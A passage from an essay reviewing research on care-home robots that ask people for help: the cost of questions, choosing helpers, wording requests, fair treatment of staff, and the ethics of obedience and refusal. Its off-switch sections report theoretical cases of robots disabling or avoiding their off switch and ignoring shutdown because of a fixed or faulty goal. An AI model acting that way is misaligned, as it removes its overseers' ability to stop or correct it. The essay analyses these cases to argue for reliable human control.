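| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The gain in explored area is convincing for such a small study. The reductions in alerts and workload were also statistically significant, but the differences in recovery time and trust were not. Even with the learned policy, more than a third of alerts did not lead to useful help.

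Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was slightly higher with fixed thresholds because those alerts came when people could see that the robot had stopped. If they are right, learned policies in general have a drawback. A care worker can plan around a robot that calls whenever it has stood still for twelve seconds, but she may never work out why a robot with a learned policy calls when it does.

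The comparison with real people also leaves out the strongest alternatives to the learned policy. In simulation with expert helpers, the learned policy explored 232 square metres, compared with 199 for fixed thresholds. But a much simpler rule reached 219 by alerting the helper when the robot's predicted progress was low alone but not with help. Spot's operators never tried that rule, so we don't know whether they would have noticed a difference between it and the learned policy. Most of them were also novices, and exploration has an unusually convenient measure of success, the area explored. If a care home measured success by trays delivered per hour, the robot could learn to call for help with blocked corridors but never about a resident who looks unwell.

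### Many days and several people

A robot that works in one home for months should need to ask less as it gets to know people. *PACT* tests this with ten simulated people in five simulated households. Each day has twelve hourly steps. The robot watches somebody begin an activity, then either helps or first asks what they are trying to do or which object they need. It remembers the answers and the results, and retrains at the end of each day. In some tests it works with one person for five days, and in others it alternates between three people over nine days.

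Versions of the robot that could ask generally helped better than versions that only guessed. The difference was greatest when the person or household changed, because what the robot had learned about one person could mislead it about the next. The best of the trained versions often either asked a lot at first and less later, or asked at a steady rate. A version that only followed two written examples asked most often and was less efficient.

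The main version learns from a reward of 1 for correctly going ahead, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one and −1 for wrongly going ahead, where c is the cost of a question. If p is the probability that going ahead would be right, and we consider one decision alone, the robot expects 2p − 1 from going ahead and 1 − p − c from asking. It should therefore ask when

p < (2 − c) ÷ 3

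Even with no penalty for asking, the robot would stop asking once it was more than two-thirds sure, because it gets no reward for an unnecessary question but a reward of 1 for a correct guess. That threshold would be far too low for a metal bowl. Another version, based on learning to defer, did about as well and has separate penalties for questions and mistakes. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for a question, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure, so this version is the better starting point for a care home.

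The simulated people always gave true answers, and a judge who knew what they wanted graded the robot's work each day. In a real home, someone would have to do that grading, and a care worker is unlikely to want the extra task at the end of a shift.

None of these rewards accounts for how tiring a question is for the person who answers it. Banerjee and colleagues tried to include this in a 2024 study of robots that feed people who can't feed themselves. When their robot meets an unfamiliar food, it can ask the diner how to pick it up. It weighs the expected benefit of asking against the effort it predicts the question will take, based on a survey that included people with limited mobility. The robot asked less when it expected questions to be more tiring. This is a better model for a care home than a fixed penalty per question, although the people who find questions most tiring may also be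 the ones who suffer most from a wrong guess.

### Helpers who train their replacement

When the care worker rescues a plate, she saves one supper and may also show the robot how to manage without her next time. With DAgger and its successors, the most useful examples come from situations the robot can't yet handle, which are often why she still does that part of the job.

Some people do this training for a living. Parolari (2026), in *Uno de los trabajos del futuro en China*, describes operators in Shenzhen who wear virtual-reality goggles and touch-sensitive gloves to teach humanoids to fold clothes, restock shelves and work in factories. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* reports that companies also hire people to operate robots in private homes. According to the Miami Herald, Encord plans a centre for remote operators who will step in when robots fail. Its co-founder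 Ulrik Hansen says that once they have learned where the system fails, the company can move the work to cheaper places. The first operators would then help make their own jobs easier to move, even if no robot replaced them.

A professional trainer at least knows what the job is. The care worker's employer hired her to look after residents, and she may not know that her work also trains the robot. Employers can reply that workers have always trained their successors and written manuals, and that a home which pays for her time is entitled to what she teaches. But an apprentice can fill only one post, while a company can copy a trained model to every home that buys the robot, so the employer gets much more than it bargained for when it set her wage.

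One answer is to ask for her consent. The home should tell her what the robot records, who receives it and whether they will use it for training. Software can use her answer to finish tonight's supper without keeping it, so she should be able to allow that use but refuse to have the answer kept. Learning to defer also requires a record of how often she is wrong, and consent to training shouldn't let a manager use that record in her appraisal. But she may agree because she is afraid of losing shifts, and refusing achieves little if her colleagues' answers train the same robot. It makes more sense for staff to negotiate the terms together.

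Another option is to pay the worker for the training as separate work. Training clearly has a market value, since Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for data. That price also covers equipment, premises and profit, and answers given in a busy dining room are probably worth less. Still, if the robot's maker uses her answers to improve its product, it is hard to see why she should supply them for free. An hourly bonus pays for her effort, but it doesn't replace her wages if the robot takes over her job.

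Giving the helpers a share in the gains would do more to address that loss. Royalties for individual answers would be hard to calculate, because a model learns from thousands of people and nobody can tell whose answer taught it to recognise a metal bowl. A fund paid for by the maker and the homes would be simpler, as would an agreement that nobody loses hours for a set period because of what the robot has learned. This could make robots more expensive for residents, who also have a claim to the savings, so the gains should be divided between residents and helpers.

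Employers also have a selfish reason to offer decent terms. A care worker who expects to lose her job if she gives the robot good answers has good reason to give vague ones. A robot that has learned to defer would then rate her answers as not very helpful and start making more of the decisions itself.

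## Choosing whom to ask and how to phrase the request

A robot that gets stuck has to find somebody who is close by, free and able to help, and then tell them exactly what it needs. Even a willing care worker can't help if she is upstairs, or if the robot says only "help me".

### Asking the driver

Fong's remotely driven robot can ask only its driver for help. Fong, Thorpe and Baur proposed treating the driver's answers as useful but limited and imprecise, like sensor readings (*Collaborative Control*, 1999). They later had eight volunteers drive such a robot around a cluttered laboratory, and fed the robot false readings to trigger extra questions (*Robot, asker of questions*, 2003).

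When the robot stopped because of a supposed rise in temperature and asked for a new safety limit, two drivers chose the highest value they could so that it wouldn't interrupt them again. A third raised the limit only slightly and expected another question. A robot that asks too often may therefore get worse answers as well as fewer.

Repeated questions were especially annoying. The battery voltage fluctuated as the robot drove, so it kept asking about low power. One driver assumed that each new message was the same question and ignored it like spam. He also wanted more detail. The robot sent a camera picture with the question "Can I drive through?", but the picture didn't make clear what the robot wanted to drive through. Fong and colleagues suggest marking the obstacle on the picture. In Cai and Mostofi's *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance* (2016),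 the robot predicts how well a person would do at a visual task before it asks for help.

The questions helped novices understand what was going wrong, but experts grew tired of them. Every robot they drove asked questions, so we can't tell whether the questions improved anyone's driving.

### Robots that plan to need help

Carnegie Mellon's CoBots could navigate an office building on their own, but they had no arms. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how a CoBot planned its requests for help before it set off. Its route planner marked every point where it would need a person, such as outside the lift, inside it and on arrival at the right floor.

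The people who had ordered an errand loaded and unloaded the robot, since they wanted the errand to succeed. People waiting for the lift pressed the buttons, which took little extra effort because they were about to press one anyway. If nobody helped within five minutes, the robot emailed the research group. Veloso and colleagues call this symbiotic autonomy, because the robot runs errands for the people who help it. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through a Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, had developed the idea with a robot that accompanied visitors.

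CoBot-2 ran for two hours each weekday for two weeks and completed 140 tasks on four floors. The tasks took 9 hours and 13 minutes, including 2 hours and 20 minutes (about a quarter) waiting for help. For each task that needed help with the lift, the robot waited about a minute for that help. The researchers also taught the robot to read the floor display with its camera, so that it could stop asking people to tell it when it had arrived.

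A care home could plan the same way. If the supper robot can't open the fire door, it can time its round to reach the door when the care worker is going through anyway.

### Who is nearby, free and likely to be right

Often the robot has several possible helpers. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, describe each by a location, a cost of asking and two probabilities. Availability, α, is the chance that the person answers at all. Accuracy, η, is the chance that an answer is right. So

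P(right answer) = α × η

P(wrong answer) = α × (1 − η)

Suppose the porter answers 90 per cent of the time and is right in 70 per cent of his answers, while the nurse answers 40 per cent of the time and is right in 95 per cent of hers. The porter then gives a right answer 63 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27 per cent of the time. The nurse's figures are 38 and 2 per cent. The porter is the better person to ask which table to clear first. If the question is whether a resident is allergic to the soup, a wrong answer is much worse than none, so the robot should ask the nurse and not serve the soup until she replies.

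The model assigns no penalty to an unanswered request because it assumes the request bothered nobody. But a request can interrupt someone who hears it and doesn't answer, such as a nurse counting tablets. The model does account for the fact that asking the same person twice, unlike reading a sensor twice, doesn't produce an independent second reading.

The robot can learn both probabilities as it works. In a simulation with two helpers who were available 70 and 40 per cent of the time, it estimated 67 and 41 per cent after 5,000 runs. A home that serves 30 suppers an evening would take more than five months to make that many deliveries, and some of the staff would have left by then.

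Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about whom a robot should fetch when it needs help at a particular place. Respondents wanted the robot to check first for somebody already there in 60 per cent of answers about a lift and 80 per cent of answers about a coffee machine. Most would walk up to 15 metres to help. They were less willing to help if the robot had asked them often or recently, and they disliked wasted trips. After walking to the lift, 69 per cent would help again within eight hours if nobody else was there, compared with 47 per cent if somebody else had turned up.

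The researchers therefore have the robot wait at the lift first, for about as long as it would take to fetch someone. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes, so it should need no more than about six in all. To choose an office, it compares expected costs. Leaving out the extra penalties for wasted trips and failed help, the cost of trying an office is

T + aA + awB + (1 − awe)R

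where T is the robot's journey to the office, A is the interruption, B is the helper's walk back with the robot and R is a large penalty for having to try elsewhere. The probabilities are a that somebody is in, w that this person is willing and e that the help works.

Suppose that in the care home A is 1, R is 10, each minute of travel costs 1, and help always works. The laundry is one minute away, but someone is there only half the time and, when there, agrees to help half the time. The office is two minutes away, and both probabilities are 0.9. The expected cost is 9.25 for trying the laundry and 6.42 for trying the office, so the robot should go to the office even though it is further away.

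In simulation, a robot that waited at the lift first disturbed half as many offices as one that went straight to an office, on a floor where somebody used the lift about every five minutes. On a floor where people came half as often, the reduction was 20 per cent. The real robot waited only about a minute at first, because curious people were following it around. After the novelty wore off, it waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before going to look for someone. A care home that measures its staff's patience with a robot in the first week will probably overestimate it for the same reason.

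### Words that a listener will understand

Once the robot has found someone to ask, it has to say what help it needs. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) had small robots assemble an IKEA table. When a step failed, the software identified what a person could do to fix it, generated possible requests from a small grammar, and chose one.

A robot that chooses the words that best fit the action it wants will prefer short phrases like "the white leg", even when there are two white legs. Inverse semantics instead scores a request by how likely a listener is to understand it correctly:

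P(listener chooses action a) = fit(words, a) ÷ Σ fit(words, a′)

The sum covers every action a′ that the listener might think the robot means. Suppose "give me the white leg" has a fit of 0.9 with each of two white legs. The chance that the listener picks the right one is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 50 per cent. If "give me the white leg that is on the black table" fits the right leg slightly less well, at 0.8, but fits the wrong one at only 0.1, the chance rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89 per cent.

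To test this, the researchers showed online participants a picture of the scene and a request, then asked them to choose which of five videos showed the requested action. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| How the robot chose its words | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Always "Help me" | 21% |
| A template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit with the action | 52% |
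| Best chance that the listener understands | 64% |
| A person wrote the request | 94% |

Sixteen people then worked on their own assembly task in the same room as the robots and helped when asked. Eight heard only "Please help me" and eight heard specific requests. People made no mistakes in 57 per cent of their attempts to help after the general request and in 78 per cent after a specific one. Specific requests also seemed to make help faster. When people didn't have to hand anything to the robot, they finished in 25 seconds instead of 33, but that difference could be due to chance. The share of problems solved within a minute differed less, at 70 per cent for the general request and 80 per cent for specific ones, because people who misunderstood could try again. That difference could also be due to chance.

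The experimenters had to step in 34 times to protect the hardware or break software loops. Those problems needed an expert, so better wording of the requests did not help.

Today's language models write far better sentences than that grammar could, but they can still produce a fluent request that fits three different plates. It is therefore still worth checking how many things in the room match the description. "Please dry the plate in my gripper" matches only one. The listener's knowledge matters too. *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* extends the method to requests that mention where an object used to be. Such a request would help someone who had been in the kitchen all evening but confuse someone who had just walked in.

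A robot that needs information can offer the person a list of options, as KnowNo does, or ask for more detail. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) describes both approaches. Choosing from a list is usually quicker.

### Who says yes

Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, had 140 people do computer maintenance in a virtual office, where a lost robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They led it to the right room in 29 per cent of cases and ignored it in 45 per cent. The researchers fitted this model to the results:

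P(help) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here h is the person's own helpfulness, which is 0 for the average person. Busyness, b, is the least time the person needs to reach their next task divided by the time they have. The share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help is ρ. For an average person, the model gives these chances of helping:

| Time available | Robot asked in one of the last five encounters | Robot asked in all five |
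|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough to help and still be on time | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough for their own task | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests made people less likely to help only when they were busy. Differences between people had an even larger effect. With no deadline, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 92 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for someone one standard deviation less helpful than average.

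In a second study, a robot using the full model asked for help about 8 times in 20 encounters, compared with about 10 for versions that ignored either busyness or individual differences. People refused it about 4 times instead of 6 or 7, and it received at least as much help. Most of the improvement came from not asking people who would have refused. The participants were playing an online game, so the numbers may differ in a care home, but busyness and personality seem very likely to matter there too.

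### Politeness, sad faces and games

In *Help Me Please*, Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) studied how robots can ask for help politely. According to Nanavati and colleagues' review of earlier work, people are more likely to help robots that are polite, give a reason and ask for less.

*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) compares three ways for a delivery robot to ask passers-by for help: speaking, showing a sad face or projecting a game onto the pavement. In one game, pushing the stuck robot made Pac-Man chase ghosts. Twenty-four people met the robot in virtual reality, where it needed them to step aside, press a traffic-light button or push it free.

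Participants found speech the clearest but also the least polite, and 16 commented on its rudeness. They said they were most willing to help with the games, especially when they had to push. The sad face made the robot seem less competent, and three people felt manipulated. People refused only 7 of the 216 requests, so the study is better evidence of how people felt than of whether they would help.

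The study also doesn't show that robots should avoid speech. The robot said things like "Please push me out of this spot" in a synthetic voice and never thanked anyone, so a politer sentence might have done much better. Some participants wanted to skip the games and just help, as a care worker carrying a hot dish surely would.

### Burdens on people who never agreed to help

Anyone who pressed a lift button for CoBot could book it for their own errands, but a passer-by who frees a delivery robot from the snow gets nothing back and saves the delivery firm the cost of sending someone. Yu and colleagues cite field studies in which people did this, and in which a window cleaner stopped work to let delivery robots pass. Helping once is an ordinary kindness, but a firm that relies on such help every day is using unpaid labour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that games could encourage this. The firm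 should pay for a recovery crew or build a robot that copes with snow.

Residents live with the robot, so they can't walk away from its requests as easily as pedestrians can. The robot should ask them for help only if they have said they would like to give it. Some may enjoy being useful, particularly if other people do nearly everything for them.

Some staff are also less free to refuse than others. An agency worker on her first shift may help every time because the manager is watching, and a robot that learns who says yes would classify her as helpful and keep asking her. Nanavati and colleagues worry that their method could burden women in this way, because people tend to expect women to be more altruistic. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly. In the earlier example, the home could add 1 to the cost of the office for each request its occupant had already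 had that shift. After three requests, the office's cost would be 9.42, slightly more than the laundry's, so the robot would take its fourth request to the laundry. Residents would sometimes wait longer for supper, but that is a reasonable trade-off for not giving one junior worker all of the interruptions.

Appeals to sympathy are acceptable when the reason is true. "The soup for room 12 is getting cold" is acceptable if a resident really will get cold soup. A sad face suggests distress that the maker has no reason to think the robot feels. For a robot on a pavement, the maker could fairly reply that nobody mistakes a cartoon face for real distress, and that eight of Yu and colleagues' participants felt good after helping the sad robot. But in a care home, a resident with dementia who can't walk safely alone may believe the robot is upset and get up to comfort it.

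Sending the question to a remote operator spares the care worker an interruption, but it may show a stranger the inside of a resident's bedroom. The robot can often send less, for example by cropping the picture to the two bowls the operator has to choose between. In bedrooms and bathrooms, the robot should ask the resident or someone in the building, and send no picture without permission from the resident and any roommate or visitor who appears in it.

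### Limiting and sharing requests

The care home's manager could set up the robot's requests as follows.

1. Go through the supper round and remove every request that the home can foresee. A doorstop or a dry cloth by the plate rack costs less than a month of questions.
2. List who may answer each kind of question. One about insulin, for example, must always go to the nurse.
3. Have the robot look first for a suitable person who is already at the spot, then wait about as long as it would take to fetch someone before it goes looking.
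4. Set a limit for each person, such as three requests a shift and none during medicine rounds. Count requests that people refuse or ignore, because those interrupt them too.
5. Let the robot ask each question once. It should store the answer for the rest of the shift and check that a sensor reading has settled before asking about it again.
6. Write requests that state the action, the object and the reason, and make it easy to say no. "Could you open the dining-room door? I can't reach the handle" is enough, followed by thanks. A shake of the head or a turned back counts as a refusal, and the robot shouldn't argue.
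7. Review the log each month with the staff. Compare requests per hour worked for agency and permanent staff, junior and senior staff, and women and men. If one group gets far more than the others, change the limits.

On some evenings everyone will reach their limit before all the suppers are delivered. The robot should then call the shift manager, who has the authority to send someone to help or take the robot off the round. If this happens every week, the home needs more staff or a better robot, and raising the limits would only hide the problem.

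## Asking about what people want and what is right

A robot may know which bowl is plastic and who is free to help, but not whether anybody wants what it is about to do. Suppose the supper robot is clearing a resident's table and finds a pile of old newspapers. It could throw them away, but he may be keeping them. Watching him won't always settle the matter. If he pushes the newspapers aside, he may have finished with them, or he may be making room for his plate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot can't become certain of a person's goal from an action that would serve another goal equally well, even if the person never makes mistakes.

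### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot gains by letting a person stop it. The robot in the game is built to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without giving the person a chance to object, announce its plan and wait for a yes or no, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose that throwing the newspapers away is worth 10 to the resident if he has finished with them and −20 if he hasn't, and that the robot puts the chance that he has finished at 0.6. The expected value of acting is

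0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Leaving the newspapers alone is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the resident always judges rightly, he will say yes in the good cases and no in the bad ones, so asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does better by its own measure if it lets him decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never loses by waiting for a person who always judges rightly, and that it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. This gain is the value of information again, so for a real question the builder still has to weigh it against the burden of the interruption.

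The result depends on the robot treating a "no" as evidence about what the resident wants. If the robot treated his answer as a random event, like a power cut, waiting for it could never beat choosing the better of acting and doing nothing. A robot with a fixed goal such as "clear every table" has the same problem. It learns nothing about its goal from being switched off, and it can't reach the goal while it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

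### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the resident gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than leaving the newspapers alone as long as he is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time. But he has to be far more reliable if the robot is already fairly sure:

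| Robot's estimate that he has finished with them | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who is always right | Asking beats the alternatives if he is wrong less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for a person, and it loses if the person could be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

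Most people who supervise robots aren't toddlers, and they may take more care when more is at stake. To represent this, the researchers also consider a person who allows an action of value U with probability

P(allow) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the resident wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows one worth −20 only 2 per cent of the time. With the robot's estimate at 60 per cent, asking him is still worth 5.1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It is an open question which pattern fits a care worker at the end of a double shift, who may approve a serious mistake because the last forty requests were harmless.

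A person's answer also depends on what they can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the players see only part of the situation. A nurse with excellent judgment may still give the wrong answer by phone because she can't see that the newspapers are covered in the resident's notes. If the resident agrees, the robot should describe the newspapers to her or send a picture.

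Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot very unsure about everything, which might seem safest, makes it less useful, especially when it has many options to choose from. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it could find out in other ways, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

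### A robot that is sure of the wrong thing

The most serious objection concerns robots whose builders have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows what the risky action is worth and can tell the robot what to do. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its software where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

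The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it calculates that this action is better in both cases. The robot is faulty and the action is harmful in 5 per cent of all cases, which lower the average value by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can raise it by at most 1.9, so people would be better off without these robots. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would lose 54.

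The result changes if the robot must shut down when told to. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that tries the risky action. Nine robots in ten earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

Even this fails if the robot can avoid the places where somebody could stop it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes properly working robots shut down as well. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on, so that it has no reason to prefer either. This works if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the robot's reward, but not if it would slightly increase it. In the care home, such a robot might take the back corridor, where there are no staff, because that route is ten seconds shorter.

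Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the software is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, but the paper doesn't solve how to guarantee that. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise keeps the off switch outside the values its system learns. For a supper robot, a red button that cuts power to the wheels is easy to build and meets most of this need. The off-switch game is then a good guide to when the robot should ask, but people in the home shouldn't have to rely on the robot's uncertainty to be able to stop it.

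### How obedient a robot should be

A robot's own estimates can be very wrong, but following every order also has drawbacks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. An obedient robot repeats each mistake. A robot that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and then does what best serves those preferences, does better on average if its model of the person is correct. This robot also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right.

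The condition about the model matters. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Suppose the supper robot's model covers only how hot the food is and how quickly it arrives. The care worker tells it to wait by the door while a resident finishes a story. The food would get colder and arrive later, so waiting would not be the best choice however the robot weighed heat against speed, and it would treat her order as a mistake.

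Models with irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues therefore advise builders to include too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys for a while and its software checks how often its model would have led it to follow a person's first order. If that share is well below 100%, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They tried this with ten orders, and it improved the results of robots with missing features without harming the others.

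"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Robots have improved a lot since then, but one that plans better can still have an incomplete idea of what a resident values. In a care home, the robot can say that an order looks like a mistake, then follow it if the care worker repeats it. This would catch many of her mistakes without letting the robot overrule her.

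### From what people want to what is right

Asking the resident about his newspapers works because he is the best judge of whether he wants them. But on a moral question, the person giving the order may be wrong. If a care worker tells the robot to take money from a resident's purse, her approval is no evidence that the robot should take it.

*Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, describes one way to give a robot moral guidance. The Andersons start with duties that usually hold but can override one another. From cases in which people have already judged what is right, their software derives a principle for settling conflicts between the duties. They tried it on a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The robot has to weigh the good the medicine would do, the harm of missing it, and the patient's right to refuse. The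 software derived the principle that a robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare.

A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much benefit the patient could lose. The robot uses these figures to calculate when to remind the patient again, and it emails the doctor only when the patient is about to come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. It would therefore let a patient refuse a vitamin pill for much longer than a heart tablet. This is a sensible way to decide when to involve somebody, but the doctor makes much of the moral judgment when choosing the figures. The Andersons also assume that the patient is a competent adult, which many residents with dementia are not.

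They think most ethicists would agree about most situations a robot meets in a limited job, and that a machine shouldn't decide by itself where ethicists disagree. But the robot needs a way to recognise disputed cases. A principle learned from easy cases will also produce an answer in a hard one, so the builders should list the disputed kinds of cases in advance and have the robot pass them to a person.

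*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) finds that even a principle as simple as "do no harm" leaves designers with difficult choices about which harms count and which of them the robot is responsible for preventing. For example, waking a resident to give him a pill harms him slightly, but letting him sleep may harm him more. The researchers would have trained people do the tasks that are too ethically complex for a robot. They also propose a Partnership Principle, under which a person may give a robot a task only if she can reasonably believe that it won't violate her own obligations in doing it. A nurse who isn't allowed to pressure a competent resident into eating therefore can't have the robot do it for her.

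### When resident, family and staff disagree

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn child does. This works for norms like knocking before entering a bedroom, but it doesn't help when members of the same community disagree.

Two people's wishes shouldn't outweigh a third person's refusal to eat, but they can if a robot adds up what everyone wants. A builder might use this method to extend the off-switch game, which has only one person in it, to several people. Suppose a resident says he has had enough supper. His daughter has asked the robot to keep offering food until he finishes, and the care worker agrees because she is worried about his weight. If another round of offers is worth −20 to the resident, 15 to his daughter and 10 to the care worker, the total is 5, so the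 robot keeps offering him food.

It makes more sense to ask who has authority over the decision, and to treat what the others say as information. A competent resident decides what he eats. The nurse decides whether his weight loss needs medical attention, and she may try to persuade him to eat. His daughter may know that he always says he is full when he feels low, which is a good reason to offer supper again in an hour. If he can no longer decide for himself, her knowledge of what he used to want matters much more, but her own wishes still shouldn't be treated as his. Who may legally decide for him is a separate question, which the home should settle before the robot takes orders from relatives.

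A builder can easily forget the resident, as the rules Briggs and Scheutz programmed into their robot show. The robot has to follow a supervisor's orders, except for some that only an administrator can give. In a care home the care worker would probably be the supervisor and the manager the administrator, so the resident would have no standing. The builder should add a role for the resident, so that the robot respects his refusals in matters concerning his own body, room and belongings, even where it doesn't have to follow his orders.

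His orders should count for something too. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) give the example of a care-home robot that wrongly leaves its post in the common area because a resident says she needs help in her room. They are right that a robot shouldn't obey just anyone, but this one should at least call a member of staff before refusing her.

### A question can make a wrong seem acceptable

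Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams found a case where a robot may do harm by asking about an unclear order. When an order is ambiguous, robots have usually asked which object the person means before checking whether they should carry out the order at all. A robot that responds to "destroy the computer" by asking "which one?" appears willing to destroy at least one computer.

In *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?* (Jackson and Williams, 2018), 60 people read about a robot with two important laboratory computers in front of it. They rated how acceptable it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how acceptable the robot would consider it. One group then imagined telling the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other imagined telling it to destroy "the computer". In both cases, the robot asked whether they meant the left or the right one. When people rated the destruction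 again, both ratings rose more in the group that had imagined the order to destroy.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, repeated this with videos of a real robot and an order to knock over a computer. Among 58 people, the groups differed by about one standard deviation on both questions, which is a large difference. The 95 per cent range for the effect on people's own views was about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

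Neither experiment shows that the robot's question caused the change. Only one group encountered an order to damage a computer, and hearing somebody calmly give such an order could affect people by itself. The researchers acknowledge this. People may also have concluded that the computers weren't important, which would be a change of mind about the facts and not about right and wrong.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) reports a third experiment, which deals with the first problem. Eighty people watched an office worker tell a robot to steal "the cash box". Half of them heard the robot ask whether he meant the green box or the red one, and the other half heard it say that it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the refusal rated the theft as less acceptable. The data were about 19 times more likely if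 the refusal lowered the ratings than if it made no difference.

So the robot's reply seems to matter. But nobody rated the theft before watching, so the question may have weakened people's disapproval or the refusal may have strengthened it. All three experiments also measured opinions online, minutes after a short story or video, so they don't show whether care workers would behave differently after a month with such a robot. Still, checking an order before asking about its details takes very little effort, so the evidence doesn't have to be strong to justify it.

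### When to refuse instead of asking

To make that check, the software in the 2020 paper lists everything the order could mean and simulates each meaning to see whether it would be forbidden or impossible. If several acceptable meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, it says what it is assuming and goes ahead. If none remains, it refuses and explains why.

Given the metal and plastic bowls, a robot like this would choose the plastic one without asking, as *Introspective Planning* does, but it would also state its assumption. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences. KnowNo would benefit from the same check, because its prediction set contains what the person probably means, whether or not the robot should do it.

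Asking is still right when the answer could make the action acceptable. The question should then be about whatever makes it doubtful, before any details:

| What an answer could change | What the robot should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several harmless things the person means | Ask which one | "Bring her cardigan", when she has two |
| Whether the action is acceptable | Ask about that first | "Take the walking frame out of room 12", which could be for repair or to keep her in bed |
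| Nothing, because it is wrong on every reading | Refuse and give the reason | "Get some cash from her purse for my taxi" |
| Nothing, because the speaker has no authority to decide | Leave things as they are and tell the person who has it | "Keep offering him food until he finishes" |

A robot's refusal can be effective. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, people told a small robot to knock down towers of drink cans, and it protested when they reached the tower it had just built. Nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent the robot to one of those first. The robot would have obeyed once it ran out of refusals, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before then. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and its protests grew into displays of distress, so we can't tell how well simply giving a reason would have worked.

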